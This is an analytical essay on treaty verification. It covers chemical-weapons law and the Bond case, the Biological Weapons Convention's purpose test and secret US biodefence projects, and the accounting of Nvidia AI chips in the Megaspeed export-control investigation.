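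A majority decision is weaker than an amendment, and a government that voted against it may claim its own reading is still valid. But the vote made that claim harder to defend. It also shows that the terms of a purpose test sometimes need clarifying. The parties had to decide what "law enforcement" includes, although they did not have to name any new drug.

### A quarrel in Pennsylvania

International investigators deal with states, not individuals, so the treaty requires each party to make the same acts crimes under its own law and try people in its own courts. Congress did this in 1998 by copying the treaty's definition almost word for word into American law. The resulting statute was very broad, and *Bond v. United States* (2014) showed how broadly prosecutors could read it.

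Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her closest friend was pregnant and that Bond's husband was the father. She took an arsenic-based compound from her employer and bought another toxic chemical online. Over several months she went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and door knob. The friend usually noticed and avoided them, but once she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

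The definition fits what she did. Both substances could cause death or lasting harm in a high enough dose. She intended to hurt someone, which is not a peaceful purpose, so it didn't matter whether the types and quantities were suitable for a peaceful purpose. The statute exempts personal defence sprays but has no general exemption for small amounts.

The Supreme Court nevertheless threw out the chemical-weapons conviction unanimously. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of the nine justices, argued that Congress would have said so more clearly if it had wanted to take over ordinary local crimes from the states. He wrote that the government's reading would turn a law about war, assassination and terrorism into a "massive federal anti-poisoning regime" that applied even to a parent who poisoned the children's goldfish with vinegar. He relied on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon",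 a term few people would use for powder on a neighbour's mailbox.

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that Bond should win but thought this reading indefensible. He argued that the statute clearly covered her conduct and that the Court should have held that Congress had no power to pass such a law. He also objected that ordinary people would now struggle to tell which poisonings were federal crimes.

Roberts's result is sensible, since Pennsylvania could punish an assault without a disarmament treaty. But his method fits awkwardly with the purpose of the definition. The drafters avoided naming chemicals so that the ban would cover unfamiliar ones. Judges who ask what people normally associate with chemical warfare in effect bring back an unwritten list, and before 2026 hardly anyone would have put frog poison on it. Quantity doesn't separate the cases either, because an assassin needs very little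 poison and may have only one victim. Roberts could still distinguish an attack on Navalny from Bond's revenge, since he counted assassination among the law's central concerns, but that distinction rests on the seriousness of the act, which the definition doesn't mention. The judgment interpreted the American statute and did not narrow the treaty.

### Acting before the poison is used

The criterion's main advantage is that it doesn't need updating when a new agent appears. A ban that depended on the schedules would not have covered the nerve agents used in Salisbury in 2018 and against Navalny in 2020.

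At least within a country, officials can sometimes apply a purpose test before an attack, despite a common objection that they can't. The American statute also bans possessing a chemical weapon and trying to get one. Prosecutors used it against a Tennessee man who had tried to buy nerve gas from an undercover agent and had talked of attacking a government building. He had not poisoned anybody, but his own words were evidence of his intention. Police need an informant or intercepted messages to make such a case, however, and they are unlikely to have either when a suspect works alone and says nothing.

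They also need a law to enforce. Pearson warned that countries without broad national laws could become havens for people supplying chemicals to terrorists, and in 2002 many governments had not yet told the OPCW what laws they had passed. India copied the treaty's definition into a 2000 act that also applies to Indian citizens abroad. But according to Indian Kanoon's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000), most of the act came into force only on 1 July 2005, eight years after the treaty took effect.

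Between governments, early action is much harder. A state can keep chlorine for its waterworks and tear gas for its police, and other governments may have only secret intelligence to suggest another purpose. OPCW staff cannot start an investigation themselves, as Arias said in March 2026 about alleged chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war. He had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further work on the allegations. In November Britain again asked Sudan to complete a national investigation and share the results, which would leave a government accused of using the weapons in charge of gathering the evidence.

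## The biological ban and its test of purpose

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), officials can look a chemical up in the schedules even when they can't judge what it is for. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which is two decades older, has no schedules. Its Article I doesn't name any microbes, set a threshold or require a count, so the ban depends entirely on purpose.

### What Article I forbids

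Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each party promises "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two kinds of things. The first is microbes, other biological agents and toxins whose type and quantity have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The second is weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" or in war.

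"In any circumstances" means that a country may not keep biological weapons even to retaliate against a biological attack. The verbs cover every stage from development to keeping an old stock, but they don't include research. A scientist may study how a microbe causes disease, and the article doesn't define when study becomes development. The article doesn't mention use either, but the parties have declared at a review conference that use would break the treaty, because nobody can use a weapon without possessing it.

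The ban applies to a microbe whatever its origin, whether scientists altered it or it came from a sick cow. The type of agent has to suit the work. A hospital needs tuberculosis bacteria to diagnose patients, but it could hardly justify having the smallpox virus, which no longer infects anyone and which only two laboratories have World Health Organization approval to hold. The quantity has to suit the work too, as with chlorine at a waterworks. Five hundred litres of a dangerous culture might be normal at a vaccine factory but would be very hard to explain at a hospital.

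"Prophylactic" means preventing disease, for example with vaccines, and "protective" covers equipment such as masks and detectors. Governments rely on these two words when they run biodefence programmes, but the words appear only in the paragraph on agents. The paragraph on weapons has no exception for protective work. Whether it bans an object depends on what the designers meant the object to do.

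A state may therefore hold any microbe, in any amount, if it has a good enough reason. Article I does not specify who decides whether the reason is good enough.

### Why a germ account would not balance

Nuclear inspectors can calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF) because plutonium does not multiply. For microbes, the accountant would have to add growth, and growth would swamp every other figure. One cell that doubled every half hour without limit would double 48 times in a day:

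2<sup>48</sup> ≈ 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> cells

A bacterium weighs roughly a trillionth of a gram, so these cells would weigh about 280 grams. After a second day at the same rate they would weigh nearly 80 billion tonnes, but real cultures stop growing when they run out of food or space. The amount a laboratory can have tomorrow therefore depends much more on its tanks and supplies than on what is in its freezer today.

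Destroying a biological stock also achieves much less than destroying plutonium. If inspectors watched a laboratory destroy 99.9% of a culture that doubles every half hour, the laboratory could replace the loss in about five hours, because ten doublings multiply a population by 1,024. A country that lost 99.9% of its plutonium would need years of reactor operation to replace it. Many microbes grow more slowly, and viruses grow only inside living cells, but a small surviving sample can still replace the whole stock. This is why there is no biological equivalent of the significant quantity (SQ). Toxins are an exception because they don't reproduce, although the organisms that make them do.

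Many dangerous microbes also occur in nature. Anthrax bacteria live in soil and kill grazing animals on several continents, so even a complete register of laboratory anthrax would leave out the bacteria in the soil. This also makes surface samples harder to interpret than in nuclear inspections. Uranium enriched to 60% doesn't occur in nature, so a speck of it on an inspector's cloth shows that somebody made it, whereas a trace of anthrax might have come in with soil on someone's boots.

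Seals and cameras wouldn't help much, because a vial of the same strain in an unwatched freezer is just as useful to its owner. A laboratory that expects a visit can destroy its cultures and regrow them from a hidden vial after the inspectors leave, so inspectors who find an empty tank learn only that it is empty that day.

Buildings, tanks and trained staff are easier to observe than microbes because they don't multiply overnight. But vaccine makers and weapons makers can use much of the same equipment, so an inspector who has counted the tanks still has to ask what they are for.

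### Three secret American projects

The United States gave up germ weapons in 1969 and helped to negotiate the treaty. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published in The New York Times on 4 September 2001, disclosed that the country had since been secretly researching how an enemy might make such weapons.

In 1997 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began a project called Clear Vision to find out how much damage a Soviet bomblet could do. The bomblet was a miniature bomb designed to release germs in a fine mist. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy some. Its spies could not find one to buy, so the agency had a replica made. Battelle, a military contractor, ran two sets of tests to measure how the contents spread and how the replica performed in different atmospheric conditions. The replica contained a harmless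 substitute for germs and lacked a fuse and other parts of a working bomb.

Around then, Pentagon specialists built a germ factory in Nevada with equipment that anyone could buy, to show how easily terrorists or a hostile government could do the same. The plant could have produced pounds of deadly germs but made only harmless substitutes. The specialists apparently also wanted to find out whether small plants have "signatures" that others could use to identify them (Brugger 2001, *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*).

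The Pentagon was also planning to make a more dangerous form of anthrax. Russian scientists had reported a modified strain that resisted their country's vaccine, at least in hamsters. American officials asked for a sample so they could test the different vaccine given to American soldiers. Russia repeatedly promised one but had not sent it by September 2001. The Defense Intelligence Agency therefore wanted Battelle to make the strain, but the work had not begun.

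### The same work under two readings

The Bush administration called all the projects "fully consistent" with the treaty. CIA lawyers had approved the bomb model because its purpose was defensive. A White House lawyer then led a review by several departments, which reached the same conclusion. Pentagon lawyers approved the anthrax plan.

The wording of Article I supports the administration most strongly on anthrax. Testing a vaccine is plainly a prophylactic purpose, and a test needs only a small amount. An altered strain also has a justification, because a vaccine that works against common strains may fail against it. The Nevada plant made no dangerous germs. Intelligence officials stressed that the bomblet was only a "portion" of a bomb and that nobody could have used it as a weapon. They could add that its American builders designed it to measure a threat, not to attack anyone.

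A State Department official rejected this argument. He held that the ban on developing or acquiring weapons barred a state from building even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason. Article I gives him some support, because its exception for protective work applies to agents and isn't repeated in the paragraph on weapons. But that paragraph has its own purpose test in the phrase "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". The Soviet designers of the bomblet certainly had hostile purposes, but the Americans who copied it apparently did not, and the treaty doesn't specify whose purpose counts in such a case.

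The CIA had considered making the anthrax strain earlier but hesitated because it had no specific report that an adversary was trying to turn it into a weapon. If nobody else is preparing such a weapon, a defender who makes the strain may create the danger the vaccine is meant to protect against. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* calls this kind of work "threat assessment" and considers it less credibly defensive than preparing hospitals or watching for outbreaks. It describes a wide grey area between permitted and forbidden work.

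People who knew the treaty well disagreed about the projects. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, former general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called the administration's reading a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the American delegation in the treaty negotiations, called the research, as reporters described it to him, "foolish, but not illegal".

The anthrax plan is probably the easiest to defend under Article I, although it sounds the most alarming. The bomb model is harder to defend because it comes under the paragraph that has no exception for protective purposes. Counting dangerous microbes would have revealed no problem with the model or the factory, because neither contained any.

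### What an outsider could have seen

Other governments could not have judged the purpose of this work before September 2001, because they did not know about it. Former officials told Miller and colleagues that even the White House did not know the full extent of the work. They said that the Pentagon had not told the White House about the Nevada factory and that nobody had briefed President Clinton on the programmes. The Pentagon's spokesperson, Victoria Clarke, claimed that all the work had gone through thorough consultation between departments, legal review and briefings to Congress. Her account conflicts with theirs, at least about the factory.

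If foreign inspectors had visited both sites, they would have found a bomblet without a fuse and records of how its contents spread at Battelle, and a small working plant in Nevada. Engineers in a hostile programme might well go through the same stage, because they too would prefer to rehearse with harmless substitutes. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to know what happened around the tests. Orders for thousands of fuses would suggest an arsenal, while results sent to the designers of vaccines and masks would suggest defence.

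A government's assurance that its work is defensive is weak evidence. The Soviet Union built an enormous germ weapons programme after it joined the treaty, and Iraq began one in the late 1980s. Both gave that assurance. Some former Clinton officials admitted that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had run the same three projects at once. A European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it much easier for others to pass off their work as legitimate biodefence.

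That objection holds even if the American lawyers were right about every project. A purpose test works between governments only if they can give each other some reason to believe their stated purposes. Leonard wanted such experiments done in the open, where scientists and the public could examine them. Openness has a risk, since an enemy may learn from a published vaccine test which strain the vaccine does not stop. But because the American projects were secret, other governments had little to rely on except the word of the United States.

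### Reporting laboratories instead of germs

While this research was under way, the parties were negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement that would have required governments to declare certain sites and admit inspectors. The talks took place in Geneva from 1995 to 2001.

The negotiators' mandate allowed them to consider lists of agents and threshold quantities, and Russia wanted both. Western governments worried that a list in the definition would make unlisted agents look lawful, and a threshold means little for an agent that can regrow overnight. The draft kept Article I as the definition of a weapon and used lists more narrowly, to help decide who had to report. The chemical schedules work similarly.

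The draft did this with declaration triggers, conditions that oblige a government to report a site or programme. By 2001 they included biodefence programmes, laboratories with the strictest containment, certain work with listed microbes and toxins, and some vaccine plants. Officials can tell whether a laboratory works with a listed microbe without deciding why. A declaration would not have settled the purpose of the work, but other governments would have known which sites and programmes to ask about.

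The negotiators, who called themselves the BWC Ad Hoc Group, were slow to agree. Their March 1997 report still had the basic duty to submit a declaration in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text that someone has not accepted (BWC Ad Hoc Group 1997). Within those brackets, a second pair enclosed the deadline, 60 days after the protocol took effect.

According to Miller and colleagues, the final draft would have made countries disclose where they did defensive research involving genetic engineering or germs likely to serve as weapons. Inspectors could have visited these sites, probably including Battelle's laboratory at West Jefferson in Ohio. The anthrax plan clearly fits that description. The bomb model and the Nevada factory fit it less well, because their testers used harmless substitutes. A disclosure rule based on a list of germs could have missed both. The rule for biodefence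 programmes might have covered them, but only if the government had declared them as biodefence.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, note that governments knew of American criticism, but few expected the United States to reject both the draft and the format of the negotiations. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect and would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk. National security officials had also warned that declarations would guide adversaries to the country's most serious vulnerabilities.

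Some officials told The New York Times that the need to keep the projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection. Asked about this, Clarke replied "Absolutely not" and said the protocol's main fault was that it would make biodefence very hard. Her explanation is closer to theirs than it sounds, because part of the difficulty was having to reveal biodefence work.

Supporters of the protocol, including most European governments, replied that it could be useful without catching every cheat. A government with a secret weapons programme would have to either leave a site off its declaration and risk exposure, or declare the site and answer questions about it. Hosts could also limit what inspectors saw, as they already did in chemical plants.

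The Americans were right that a declaration cannot establish purpose and that a cheat can omit a site, as Iran did with its undeclared nuclear locations. The road-map objection is less convincing. It is a strong reason not to publish vaccine test results, but a much weaker reason to refuse to disclose that a laboratory in Ohio does biodefence work. The risk of cheating is also a reason to keep declarations, because even if they rarely expose a hidden programme, fewer would be exposed without them.

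### The talks in late 2026

The negotiators worked by consensus, so the American refusal stopped them even though several delegates wanted to continue. The parties returned to verification only in 2022, when they set up the current working group, which also works by consensus.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated that October, recommends that the parties create another group to develop a verification system. The new group would consider mandatory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, investigations of suspected breaches and possibly a new organisation. The draft's section on verification lists no agents, sets no thresholds and doesn't change the definition in Article I.

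The working group hoped to adopt the report in December 2025 but failed. When that session closed, delegates had reached page 21 of a 29-page draft and agreed about half of the text, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), by Richard Guthrie, who reports on the meetings for non-governmental groups. They made modest progress in February 2026 and much more in August. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that they had agreed 93.5% of the text, at least informally, by the end of the August session.

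That percentage makes the report look closer to adoption than it may be. Delegations have agreed to each paragraph on the assumption that they will later agree to the whole report. If they don't, none of them is bound by the paragraphs. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) lists some obstacles. The United States questioned the references to "legally-binding" measures, and Iran and Russia had objected to the direction of the draft in earlier sessions. Delegates also disagreed about what the new verification group should be allowed to discuss. A Dutch diplomat resolved most of that dispute by borrowing wording from Article I.

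Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. The chair has suggested that some decisions could take effect at the 2027 review conference. But the October 2025 draft would have the new group report on verification to the following review conference, due in 2032, so governments may spend another five years negotiating which laboratories they have to declare.

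## Counting AI chips and the Megaspeed shortfall

An accountant can draw up a balance for AI chips much as for plutonium, because a company that loses a chip has to buy another, and very few factories can make the most advanced ones. This works less well for microbes, since a laboratory can regrow a lost one from a single vial.

The US government has reason to want such a balance because it has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Most of the chips in dispute are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). The best-known gap in the accounts concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia.

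### 136,000 imported, 86,000 found

Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company. It had $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year, yet it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion. More than half were Blackwell chips, which American companies may not send to China without a licence.

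Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report from a research institute that tracks AI hardware, quotes both of Bloomberg's figures. The calculation is the one for material unaccounted for (MUF), with no opening stock and no recorded removals:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports

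The usual discrepancy at reprocessing plants is below 1%. Nvidia's largest racks hold 72 GPUs each, so the missing chips would fill almost 700 of them.

Nvidia says it has found no evidence of diversion. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, the company told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be, and said in December that it had also checked warehouses that held the missing hardware, but gave no number. By October 2026 Nvidia was claiming to have identified "substantially" all of the chips, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that Nvidia "counted every one". That is a stronger claim, because "substantially" all could leave some chips unidentified, and even 1% of the imports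 would be 1,360 GPUs.

The warehouse explanation is plausible. Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before being set up. But he also said that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections: "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. The listing was in June 2025, so if Huang has the order right, the refusals came before the warehouse checks and do not contradict them. Nvidia also told Washington that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, which is more awkward for the company.

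Nvidia is not an independent inspector either. It profited from the sales, and Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who was running Megaspeed when American agents interviewed her in June 2025. He denies giving her sensitive information. The equivalent in nuclear safeguards would be a fuel supplier that inspected its own customer and published only the conclusion.

### What else could fill the gap

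Customs records show what entered a country, but a full balance also requires records of what left. If Megaspeed legally sold some servers to another company in Malaysia, they would still count as its imports but would no longer be at its sites. A server shipped to Malaysia and later to Indonesia might be counted twice as an import. Neither possibility alone looks large enough to explain a shortfall of 50,000 GPUs, but nobody outside the company can rule them out without records of sales and transfers.

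It is also somewhat unclear which two numbers to compare. Stanciuc describes the 50,000 as a shortfall in Nvidia's count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners. If so, Nvidia's sales records were incomplete, and the chips may not be missing. The Bloomberg passage that Epoch AI quotes supports the other reading, that Nvidia looked at the hardware and found too few chips.

Incomplete sales records would not be surprising, because Nvidia sells most of its data-centre GPUs to distributors and server assemblers, which then deal with the final customers. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* points out that chips become much harder to trace once they are inside complete systems. Huang described the leak as "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

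The number of imported chips to account for also kept growing. Malaysian records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after the no-sale listing. They were worth about $787 million, or roughly $45,000 each. Nvidia says the Commerce Department allowed it to send parts and replacement components after the ban, but this delivery seems far too large to count as replacement components.

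### Where the investigations stand

As of 4 December 2026, nobody had proved that Megaspeed diverted any chips, and the company denies it. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The following month, American agents and Singaporean police checked Megaspeed in person. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (2026). Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the statement announced no charges.

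*US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six companies linked to it on its Entity List on 23 November. They now need a licence for American exports and will probably not get one. The department based its decision on a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion (official rule, quoted in the Bot Mutiny blog post *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). It does not claim in the rule that a diversion took place, so the listing is a precaution and is not further evidence of diversion.

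Two other governments are looking at parts of the case. Since February 2025, Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations in server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026). Malaysia is trying to find out whether a Megaspeed subsidiary's imported hardware later left the country, Tom's Hardware reports in *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The Malaysian inquiry could matter most for the account because it might supply the missing figure for removals.

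Huang told the senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China but did not think Megaspeed was responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). He also said Nvidia was still looking into the possibility. If the company had really counted every chip and found it in the right place, it would have little left to look into, at least for the chips in the original count.

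### An exact count of an incomplete list

Counting chips does not involve the measurement errors that occur at a reprocessing plant, because each server and GPU has a serial number. If an inspector reads the numbers correctly, the material unaccounted for should be zero, as in a store of sealed cans.

Finding a large gap should also take very little work. Suppose an inspector had the serial numbers of all 136,000 imported GPUs, picked some at random and asked to see them. If 50,000 were really gone, the chance that any one pick would be present is 86,000 ÷ 136,000, or about 63%. The chance that six picks would all be present is

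0.632<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.064

so six requests would have a 94% chance of exposing the gap. If only 100 GPUs were missing, the inspector would have to ask for about 3,100 to have a 90% chance of choosing at least one of them. That is a few days' work for a small team.

However, the inspector must choose which chips to check from the list of imports, not from the chips on show. Reading the number on every GPU in a data centre cannot reveal that others are missing. Nvidia's catalogue of 86,000 GPUs is this sort of count, and it becomes useful only when somebody compares it with a list drawn from other records, as Bloomberg did with the customs data.

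Serial numbers can also reveal where a chip came from after it is found. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 rack as security for a $14 million loan. The journalists looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and traced it to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. Gigabyte matched the servers to shipments it had sent to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny (*Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*) and TechSpot (*Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026). Gigabyte said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai.

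This is stronger evidence of diversion than an unexplained gap because it concerns a specific machine in a specific place, but it does not show who moved the machine. The data centre has links to Alice Huang, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent hardware there. *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a reposted market report, repeats that caveat. Some advanced Nvidia chips are in China legally, so a useful registry would have to record licences as well as locations. Washington has licensed some sales of the older H200 since December 2025, and Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 have arrived.

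Even with a complete registry, inspectors would need to visit sites repeatedly. Smugglers have removed GPUs from servers after an inspection, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has been accused of setting up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits before shipping the chips onwards. Most chip inventories have no equivalent of the seals and cameras used in nuclear safeguards, so inspectors may not know whether the chips they counted last month are still there.

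Electricity capacity provides a rough check on chip counts that does not depend on the owner's paperwork. In another case, a Bangkok firm reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Grunewald notes that all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts. American officials similarly became suspicious of Megaspeed because it had imported more hardware than its known data centres seemed able to hold. But chips in storage use no power, so this check cannot distinguish chips sitting in a warehouse from chips that have been smuggled elsewhere.

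### Estimating what nobody recorded

Chip accounts for known importers leave out smugglers who never appeared in any investigation. To estimate the total, Epoch AI ran thousands of simulations, each with different values for the uncertain quantities. Its median estimate is that smugglers had taken AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

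Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. Its diversion method starts with chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing. The allegations for 2024 and 2025 add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduces this total because some claims may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

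The answer depends heavily on the detection rate. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have detected between 10% and 80% of the total, with a median of 25%. (A note in the same report gives the upper end as 60%.) Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents did reach China. The total would then be

150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000

but at a detection rate of 10% it would be 1.5 million, and at 80% about 190,000. No one has measured this rate for chips. Epoch borrowed partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where the corresponding figures are 25% and 33%. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but it applies better to companies that leave invoices than to couriers with a few GPUs in a suitcase.

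The resale method estimates the number of smuggled chips from sales inside China, where selling them is not a crime and dealers advertise. Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers selling 204 to 12,000 chips each. Taking 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, roughly the geometric midpoints of those ranges, sales would be 120,000 chips. Epoch's median assumption is that 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, which would bring the total to about 146,000.

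| Method | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined interval is narrower partly because Epoch averaged simulated results from the two methods, so a high value from one was often averaged with a moderate value from the other. This would make the estimate more precise if the methods were independent, but several cases appear in both, and the same chips may well appear once when they leave a supplier and again when a dealer sells them.

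Two cases also account for 89% of all the alleged diversion. Epoch counts Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, because it assumes that most were fast Blackwell chips. An American case against employees of the server maker Supermicro adds another 141,000. Epoch allows for the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled nothing, but it would need to lower its estimate if Nvidia could show convincingly that all 50,000 GPUs were in warehouses.

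Newer allegations, however, involve more chips than Epoch's entire list of diversions, though nobody knows how far the two overlap. Grunewald writes that two unnamed people told The Information, a technology news site, about shipments worth at least $7.5 billion that took some 240,000 banned chips into China.

Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because the ChinaTalk estimate built on the Center's figure and Epoch modelled its resale method on the Center's work.

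Documents that name specific shipments cover only a small part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than 1% of Epoch's $1.7 billion valuation of the Megaspeed shortfall. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so its total is a minimum. Epoch's figure is a much better guide to the likely scale of smuggling, but its range is too wide for a government to judge from year to year whether enforcement is working.

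### Asking a chip where it is

A registry would be more useful if inspectors could check a chip's location without travelling to it. One method relies on the speed of light. A computer at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip combines the number with a secret key stored in its circuits and returns the result, which only that chip could have produced. The computer times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the greatest possible distance is

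distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km per second ÷ 2

If a computer in Singapore receives the reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km. A chip in Malaysia's data centres just across the strait could easily pass this test. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds over fibre. A cautious inspector would allow for a radio link, which carries signals about 50% faster than fibre, and set the limit at 750 km.

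Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves very little, since the owner or network traffic may have delayed it. The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key and puts it in another machine. And a chip has to be switched on and connected to reply, so the boxed chips in Megaspeed's warehouses could not have replied wherever they were. If a chip did not reply for a long time, inspectors would have to go and look, as they do when a seal is broken.

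Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already identifies the GPUs in a data centre and their location, and the Commerce Department can use the results in audits. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the software. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

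The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. It should make inventories much cheaper for honest owners and may reveal when a group of chips stops reporting. That does not settle whether a dishonest owner could falsify its results, or whether outsiders should accept results from the seller's own software.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have to set a new condition for exports of advanced AI chips. The chips would need a mechanism, either for tracking their location or for monitoring inventories, that can prevent their diversion to countries of concern such as China. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to the journalist Eastland.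 House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and the bill had changed only minimally.

The Act was not yet law on 4 December. Congress still had to publish and pass the combined package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia's own announcement is the most obvious evidence against this objection, since a company can hardly require its customers to use a tool that doesn't work. The bill also accepts inventory monitoring as an alternative to location tracking, and accountants have long done this for goods with serial numbers.

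The feasibility objection still has some force against the word "prevent". Officials can use a location check to learn that a chip has moved or stopped responding, but the check can't stop anyone from moving it. Strictly preventing diversion would require chips that don't work in the wrong country, and engineers would then have to make sure that no fault or attacker could switch off lawful data centres. The objection is weak if the Commerce Department settles for reliable detection, but much stronger if it demands a mechanism that a determined owner with physical possession of the chip cannot defeat.

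### Using a chip from another country

Even if inspectors found all of Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs in Malaysia and Indonesia, with every serial number in order, a Chinese company could still have been using them. A cloud customer can send its data and programs over the internet, train a model on the chips, and download the finished weights without any chip crossing a border.

Renting chips in this way was a large part of Megaspeed's declared business, and its customers included the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia and took some of those companies' assets as security, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.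 That may be true, since a customer that can use chips remotely has much less reason to smuggle them.

Until November 2026 such rentals were generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Nvidia defended them as a way to keep American technology in the lead. Critics called them a loophole, because the controls were meant to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, and the location of the chips hardly affects that. Epoch's estimate excludes rented chips. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

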